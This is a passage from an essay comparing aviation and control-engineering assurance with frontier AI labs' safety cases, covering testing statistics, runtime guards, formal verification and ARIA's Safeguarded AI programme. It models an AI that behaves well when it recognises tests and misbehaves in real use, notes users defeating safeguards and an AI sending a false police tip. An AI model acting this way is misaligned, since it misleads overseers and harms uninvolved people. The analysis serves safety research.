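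A report also cannot cover uses that come later. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 29 September it added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents built on the same model (OpenAI, 2026). An agent that runs all day has more opportunities to go wrong than a chatbot that waits for questions, so tests of one may be a poor guide to the other. No outside authority had to decide whether the new use needed a new assessment.

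Labs also publish reports mostly on models they have chosen to release. Anthropic's August report was a partial exception, because it covered an internal model called Model 2 that the company had no plans to release. Outsiders would also need to see the cases a lab rejected, and how close they came to approval, to judge how strict its standard is.

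## The two sets of acceptance criteria compared, and what alignment can learn

Control engineers and frontier AI labs ask for different things before they put a system into use:

| | Control practice | Lab practice |
|---|---|---|
| Stated requirement | A property an outsider can check, such as "extend the spoilers only on the ground" | Broad aims, such as making severe harm unlikely, with thresholds mostly in words |
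| Operating domain | A stated range of speeds, altitudes and weather | Almost any task, for almost anyone who accepts the terms of use |
| Model of the system | Equations for the plant, with an estimate of their error | Descriptions of possible threats, but no equations for the users or the computers a model can reach |
| Evidence for rare failures | Analysis, duplicate hardware and strict development rules | Capability tests, attacks by hired testers, monitoring after release |
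| Margin for error | A number, often a gain margin of 2 to 5 | Judgement |
| Fallback | A trusted backup controller, a pilot or a shutdown system | Filters, blocked accounts, a return to an older model |
| Who decides | An outside authority | The developer's executives |
| Who bears the burden of proof | The developer, before use | The developer, by a standard it wrote itself |
| Duty to investigate failures | Official investigators examine serious accidents | The developer investigates and mostly chooses what to publish |

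The control column describes airliners, the strictest case. Refinery owners and American carmakers need much less outside approval.

### What counts as the system

The FAA certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers. It doesn't certify software by itself, so an autopilot wins approval only as part of a particular aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain that hazards lie in a system's surroundings, so nobody can judge how safe a mechanism is without knowing where people will use it. They divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps:

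1. Describe the environment, including the people in it.
2. State what the system has to do.
3. Work out how it could cause harm.
4. Set safety requirements, including acceptable failure rates.
5. Check that those requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it and verify that it meets the requirements.
8. Write an assurance case (a broader term for a safety case) that ties the evidence together.

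Nobody knows in detail how a trained model works, which makes steps 6 and 7 difficult for any learned system. The first five steps are also difficult for a general-purpose model, because its developer doesn't know what people will build with it.

When the purpose is narrow, engineers can follow the steps fairly closely. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learned by reinforcement learning to recommend sepsis treatment, including doses of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. A sudden large change in dose can injure the patient. The first version recommended such a change in 35 per cent of cases, while clinicians had made one in 3 per cent of the same cases. The team trained the program with a penalty for large changes and gave it information about the relative change in dose, which reduced the figure to 8 per cent. That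 is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, but a doctor can see what the hazard was, what the team did about it and how much of it remains.

A lab could fairly object that it can't do this for every use of a chatbot. Bloomfield and Rushby accept the difficulty and suggest that labs work through representative applications as well as the worst cases. Habli and colleagues, who want one safety case to cover the whole system, add that some behaviour is worrying wherever people use the model. An example is a model that hides its behaviour during tests. The lab can look for such behaviour before anyone has chosen an application, and the hospital or company that builds the product can analyse the rest. This division of work seems sensible, but the hospital may assume that the lab has checked for dosing errors, while the lab assumes that the hospital will.

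### What 10,000 clean trials show

Suppose a lab runs a model on 10,000 test tasks and sees no serious failure. By the 3/n rule, it can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. If people then use the model a million times a day, a rate just under that limit means about 300 serious failures a day. To lower the limit to three a day, the lab would need a million trials without a serious failure. To lower it to one a year, it would need about 1.1 billion.

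These figures also assume that the trials resemble real use. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe an autonomous car that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening. They conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles, but warn that this could stop being true if human drivers got used to autonomous cars and drove more aggressively around them. By the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule, their conclusion has only 63 per cent confidence, and the 95 per cent limit is three failures per million miles.

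Labs can argue that a clean result on their tests should count for more than 10,000 ordinary conversations, because they pay skilled people to make the model fail instead of picking tasks at random. That is probably true for the kinds of failure those people look for, but the 3/n rule doesn't apply to tasks chosen this way, and nobody has a formula to replace it. Bloomfield and Rushby write that AI testing lacks theories that lead "from something measured to something useful". They also say that developers of critical systems need different methods, and cannot reach the required reliability by trying harder with everyday ones.

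This lesson carries over almost unchanged because the arithmetic is the same for any system. Testing can support a claim that a model rarely gives a user a wrong date, but not a claim that it will cause a catastrophe less than once in a billion uses. For that, a lab needs other evidence, such as evidence that the model lacks the necessary ability or that something outside the model limits what it can do.

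### Margins and guards

Labs could express their margins as numbers more often than they do. Suppose a lab's case for release allows at most one harmful request in 100 to get through. If the model fails to refuse 8.5 per cent, as GPT-6 Astra did, and the lab estimates that a classifier misses a tenth of those, the total is within the limit. It would exceed the limit if the classifier missed more than 11.8 per cent, so the true miss rate can be at most 1.18 times the estimate. That factor isn't comparable with a gain margin, but it shows reviewers how far off the estimate can be before the case for release fails.

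Engineers who can't trust a component usually add a guard, or runtime monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of guards in the company and national AI frameworks they examined. Those frameworks relied on having testers attack the model and on adjusting the model itself, an approach Bloomfield and Rushby compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse". Labs have since added more safeguards around their models, including the classifiers and monitors that OpenAI used for Astra. But a classifier is also a learned model, so engineers can't check it as thoroughly as the braking rule in a Simplex system.

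Physical limits are easier to trust. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't hold enough fissile material. They consider this argument much stronger than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. An AI lab can sometimes make the same kind of argument. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 could not have sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police from a computer with no internet connection.

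Removing all of a model's access makes it much less useful, but a developer can often limit the access instead. If an agent can spend at most £100 a day and can't delete backups, the owner knows the largest direct loss from spending and deleted backups, however strangely the agent behaves. Such limits work badly when the harm comes from what the model writes. A guard that checks whether a chemistry answer helps someone make a weapon needs knowledge of chemistry, and may need to be nearly as capable as the model it is guarding. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards where checking a result is simpler than producing it, which is true of a spending limit but not of most advice.

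### Who has to show what

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed so far, including the framework by Buhl and colleagues. They mainly object that the developer starts the safety case too late, after finishing the model, and then argues that the model is safe because tests found no serious problem. They write that an aerospace system is safe to deploy because engineers reduced the danger throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

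To manage the risk from a model's knowledge about biological weapons, Feakins and colleagues would have a lab start with the documents it trains on, then train the model to refuse, add further safeguards and name a "risk owner" who accepts the remaining risk. They also object to counting only catastrophes, which some AI researchers define as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. If a model had learned the wrong goal, a safety engineer would record that as a hazard from the start and then estimate how bad it could get, rather than wait until the expected damage reached a billion dollars.

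Labs can reasonably answer that nobody designs the weights of a frontier model, so they can't design safety into it the way an engineer designs it into a wing. Habli and colleagues concede that designing for safety is perhaps one of the hardest aims to achieve with these models. Training can still reduce a particular hazard, as it did in the sepsis program, but the developers there could measure that hazard as a change in dose. Nobody has an equally good measure of whether a model has learned the wrong goal. The lesson therefore applies to choices such as what to train on, and much less to training general good behaviour.

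Dalrymple and colleagues think that, above some level of risk, developers should bear the burden of showing safety. The talk *Provably Safe AI* goes further and proposes that artificial general intelligence should be illegal without at least a quantitative bound on its risk, as a drug would be. No developer can now supply such a bound for catastrophic harm, so the rule would amount to a ban. Some people would welcome a ban, but they should argue for it openly. The comparison with drugs works better for common and less severe harms, since drug companies estimate the rate of side effects from trials without proving anything about the human body.

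Deciding how much risk to accept is different from measuring it. Bloomfield and Rushby call it a social and political question, and note that Britain's approach to tolerable risk came from a public inquiry into nuclear safety. At AI labs, a few executives make this decision for people who never agreed to bear the risk. The executives have no special claim to decide alone, even though outsiders might also decide badly and a public inquiry is slow. Those are problems to address when choosing how to consult the public.

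### The proposal to demand proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to supply something close to what control engineers ask for. Their group includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, one of the creators of the Reluplex solver. A "guaranteed safe" AI system, as they define it, comes with three things:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
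- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that others can check

A control engineer would recognise these as the plant model, the requirement and the Lyapunov function. The AI can remain a black box as long as the verifier can show that the AI's behaviour meets the specification.

They support the demand for theory with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the collapse rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

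The proofs can allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 1 in 10,000, that gives 90 per cent for 1,000 steps but only 37 per cent for 10,000. Someone also has to justify the value of ε. Engineers who use Gaussian processes have to justify their smoothness assumption too, but they have measurements of one machine, while a model of how people respond to a chatbot would have to cover far more.

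The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that no usable world model exists for the threats that matter most. Its first example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal checker to guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not cause a failure, but they proved nothing about the landing. According to one analysis the essay cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in a Mars mission.

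Biology is even harder to model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell, but a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The essay concludes that nobody will prove a new virus harmless to people any time soon. A developer also couldn't model whether a chatbot's answer will mislead someone, because the user may post it anywhere, and even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.

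A commenter replied that the essay attacks an unnecessarily ambitious version of the idea, because proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain listed pathogens doesn't require simulating the human body. This is a good answer for listed pathogens, but it doesn't cover new ones, which are a large part of what people fear from AI.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the general objection and reply that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, which a world model only makes explicit. They are right, and making those beliefs explicit is an advantage. They also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to be a serious danger, an accurate enough world model must be possible. This argument is weaker, because a system can do great damage without predicting the world well. For example, a clumsy agent could delete a hospital's records without having an accurate model of the hospital.

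The specification may be an even bigger problem. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who follows it. A developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues don't claim to have a complete definition of harm, but they suggest several ways to work without one, including limited specifications for particular uses and sets of alternative specifications.

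Bloomfield and Rushby welcome the proposal as an exception to the weak methods elsewhere, but say that it covers only three of their eight steps: the environment, the safety requirements and the verification. It does not explicitly include finding the hazards, checking that the requirements cover them or assembling the overall case, which they consider the most important steps and the most likely to go wrong. According to them, investigators have traced all the failures behind modern aircraft accidents to the checking of requirements and none to verification, so even a perfect verifier would not have prevented the two 737 MAX crashes.

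### What happened to Guaranteed Safe AI

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and that began in mid-2024. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its output. Ammann, who now runs the programme, wrote in her revised plan of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

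The programme had already changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the programme had stopped choosing a team to develop specialised machine learning. Frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the abilities the team would have worked on. ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. It also dropped a planned round of funding for applications in physical systems and turned towards cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available".

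The new plan is closer to what control engineers have already achieved. AI agents will search for proofs about software and control systems, and a small, trusted program will check them. Ammann gives Lyapunov functions as the standard example of something hard to find but much easier to check. She also acknowledges that as this work grows, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine carefully.

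Dalrymple has become less hopeful about proofs as the main defence. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he says that in 2022 he expected the work to take five to ten years, and that the result would now come too late to stop dangerous superintelligence from being deployed. He still thinks it is technically possible to contain a very powerful AI and use it for problems with a single correct answer, in fields where people can reliably check the specification. He estimates that such problems account for 5 to 12 per cent of economic output.

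Even if that guess is right, about nine-tenths of the economy would be out of reach, and a company that could sell only verified answers would struggle against one that sold a general assistant. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar point, supporting the use of AI to write verified software but denying that this can replace work on AI safety.

The proposal has therefore produced a research programme for verified components, but not yet a way to approve a frontier model. Secure software would still be valuable because it limits what an attacker or a misbehaving model can do.

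### Where the comparison breaks down

An aircraft's aerodynamics don't depend on what its passengers know about the autopilot, but people change their behavior when they get a new AI model. They learn to rely on it, connect it to other software and find uses that its developer never considered. Bloomfield and Rushby note that trained operators run many critical systems, whereas anyone can use a chatbot. If a lab managed to write down a model of its users' behavior, it would soon have to revise it, partly because its own product had changed that behavior.

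People also disagree about what an AI model should do, whereas they agree that an aircraft should stay in the air. For example, a request to find the flaws in a piece of software may come from its owner or from a thief. Refusing would fail the owner and helping might serve the thief, so no specification based only on the wording of the request can get both cases right.

Deliberate attack makes failure rates harder to interpret. An aircraft meets dangerous gusts by chance, but people search for prompts that defeat a safeguard. If only one prompt in a billion works, ten thousand random tests have a 1 in 100,000 chance of including one. Once somebody finds such a prompt and posts it online, everyone who copies it succeeds until the lab responds. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got around its precautions within a day.

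The nuclear industry handles this by stating a "design basis threat", the strongest attack that a plant must withstand. An AI lab could say, for example, that its safeguards should hold against one skilled person with 100 hours and $10,000. Outsiders could then test that claim and argue about whether the assumed attacker is strong enough.

A language model, unlike a controller, might also behave better because it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the tasks it takes to be real, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 99 tests out of 100, it misbehaves in one test in 10,000, and has a 37 per cent chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. At a million real uses a day, it would fail 10,000 times a day, while the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 300. Making the tests harder to recognise helps more than running more tests of the same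 kind. A lab can do that by replaying real tasks, though it can't be sure that the model has no other clue that it is being tested.

The lack of a trusted backup limits the use of Simplex. If an AI agent manages a company's accounts and the staff who used to manage them have left, nobody can take over when a monitor detects a problem. An older model may be available, but it may share the newer one's faults. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies.

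One difference helps the labs. A chatbot can stop at almost any moment, and a refusal usually does little harm, whereas an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. An agent partway through moving a company's data is more like the aircraft, because stopping can do harm.

Most of the other differences make AI harder to assure than a flight controller. They give good reason to doubt that a lab can copy the engineers' methods, but they don't justify accepting weaker evidence. If anything, a system with attackers and no backup needs stronger evidence.

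### The case against the control engineers

The downsides of caution rarely appear in accident reports. Slow approval has helped keep newer controllers out of airliners and drug factories, but the engineers who reported this did not estimate how many people would have been better off without the delay.

About 126 people die for every 10 billion miles driven in the United States. If a learned driving system would halve that rate, and its cars would cover 10 billion miles a year, each year of delay would result in 63 deaths that the system would have prevented. An engineer who counts only the deaths the system causes will overlook these and wait too long. But if regulators approve the system early and it is twice as deadly as a human driver, it would cause 126 extra deaths a year until someone withdraws it. Which policy is better depends on how likely the system is to be good and how quickly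 regulators would notice if it were not.

The argument is much weaker for a risk of irreversible harm. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of ending humanity, the harm would appear infinite in an ordinary risk assessment, which would rule out any release. They turn to the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a developer must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly out of proportion to the gain. The principle avoids calculating with an infinite harm, but it still depends on estimating a probability that nobody can measure.

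The engineers' rules can also reward paperwork. Habli and colleagues warn that a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise that does little for safety, a problem highlighted by the review that followed the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan. They concede that critics have found no robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that organisations adopt them mainly because the idea looks sound.

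That admission is awkward for Feakins and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the earlier one. They argue that AI labs have weak grounds for borrowing the safety case if they leave out the methods that go with it. But if nobody has shown that the full method works either, labs can't be sure that adopting all of it would make their models safer. The best reason to adopt it is the more modest one that a written argument lets a critic point to the step that fails.

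If Bloomfield and Rushby are right that failures of verification have caused no accidents in modern aircraft, strict verification may have worked very well, but it may also have used money that would have done more good if spent looking for hazards that engineers had missed. AI labs that copied aviation's extensive test records without its hazard analysis would leave out the more important part.

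### Lessons that need no proof

Labs could immediately adopt several of the engineers' habits, such as rewarding people who build counterexamples. Control engineers published Rohrs's attack on their own algorithms, and Åström thanked him for it. The attack was so useful because Rohrs and his colleagues found the mechanism behind the failures, which let others design repairs. A lab gets much less from paying for a successful attack if it only trains the model to refuse that one prompt.

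Some attacks are too dangerous to publish in full. The lab can still say which assumption failed and keep the recipe private.

Publishing assumptions also takes little effort. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend attaching "defeaters" to a safety argument, written doubts that its authors must refute or accept as a remaining risk. A lab might claim that a model can't replace the experts a weapons team would need, and list as a defeater that its testers had only 16 hours. It could also say in advance what number would change its mind. Mowshowitz could not find such a number in Anthropic's case for Fable 5.2. A lab may worry that publishing one will restrict its later decisions, but outsiders need it to tell whether the lab's judgement is sound or just convenient.

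Expanding a model's use in stages works best when the size of each stage is proportional to the evidence so far. If a model has completed n uses without a serious failure, then by the 3/n rule the expected number of failures in the next n uses is at most about three, whatever n is. A lab that at most doubles the total number of uses at each stage could go from 10,000 uses to over a million in seven stages. If it went straight from 10,000 uses to a million a day, it would risk 300 failures on the first day.

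The time this takes depends mostly on how quickly the lab notices failures. The seven stages take a week if it needs a day, and more than a year if it needs two months, as Anthropic did to detect and report the false police tip. Competition would make such a delay expensive, which gives labs a good commercial reason to detect failures faster. Three failures would be far too many for harm on the scale of a pandemic, so this method suits only harms that people can recover from.

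Investigating failures doesn't require a theory either. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion in 1988, and high-rise housing after 72 people died in the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017. The AI incidents that labs have disclosed so far, such as the false tip, seem to have done much less damage. If labs had to report such incidents and let outsiders examine them, they could learn some of the lessons these industries learned from disasters, with far less harm.
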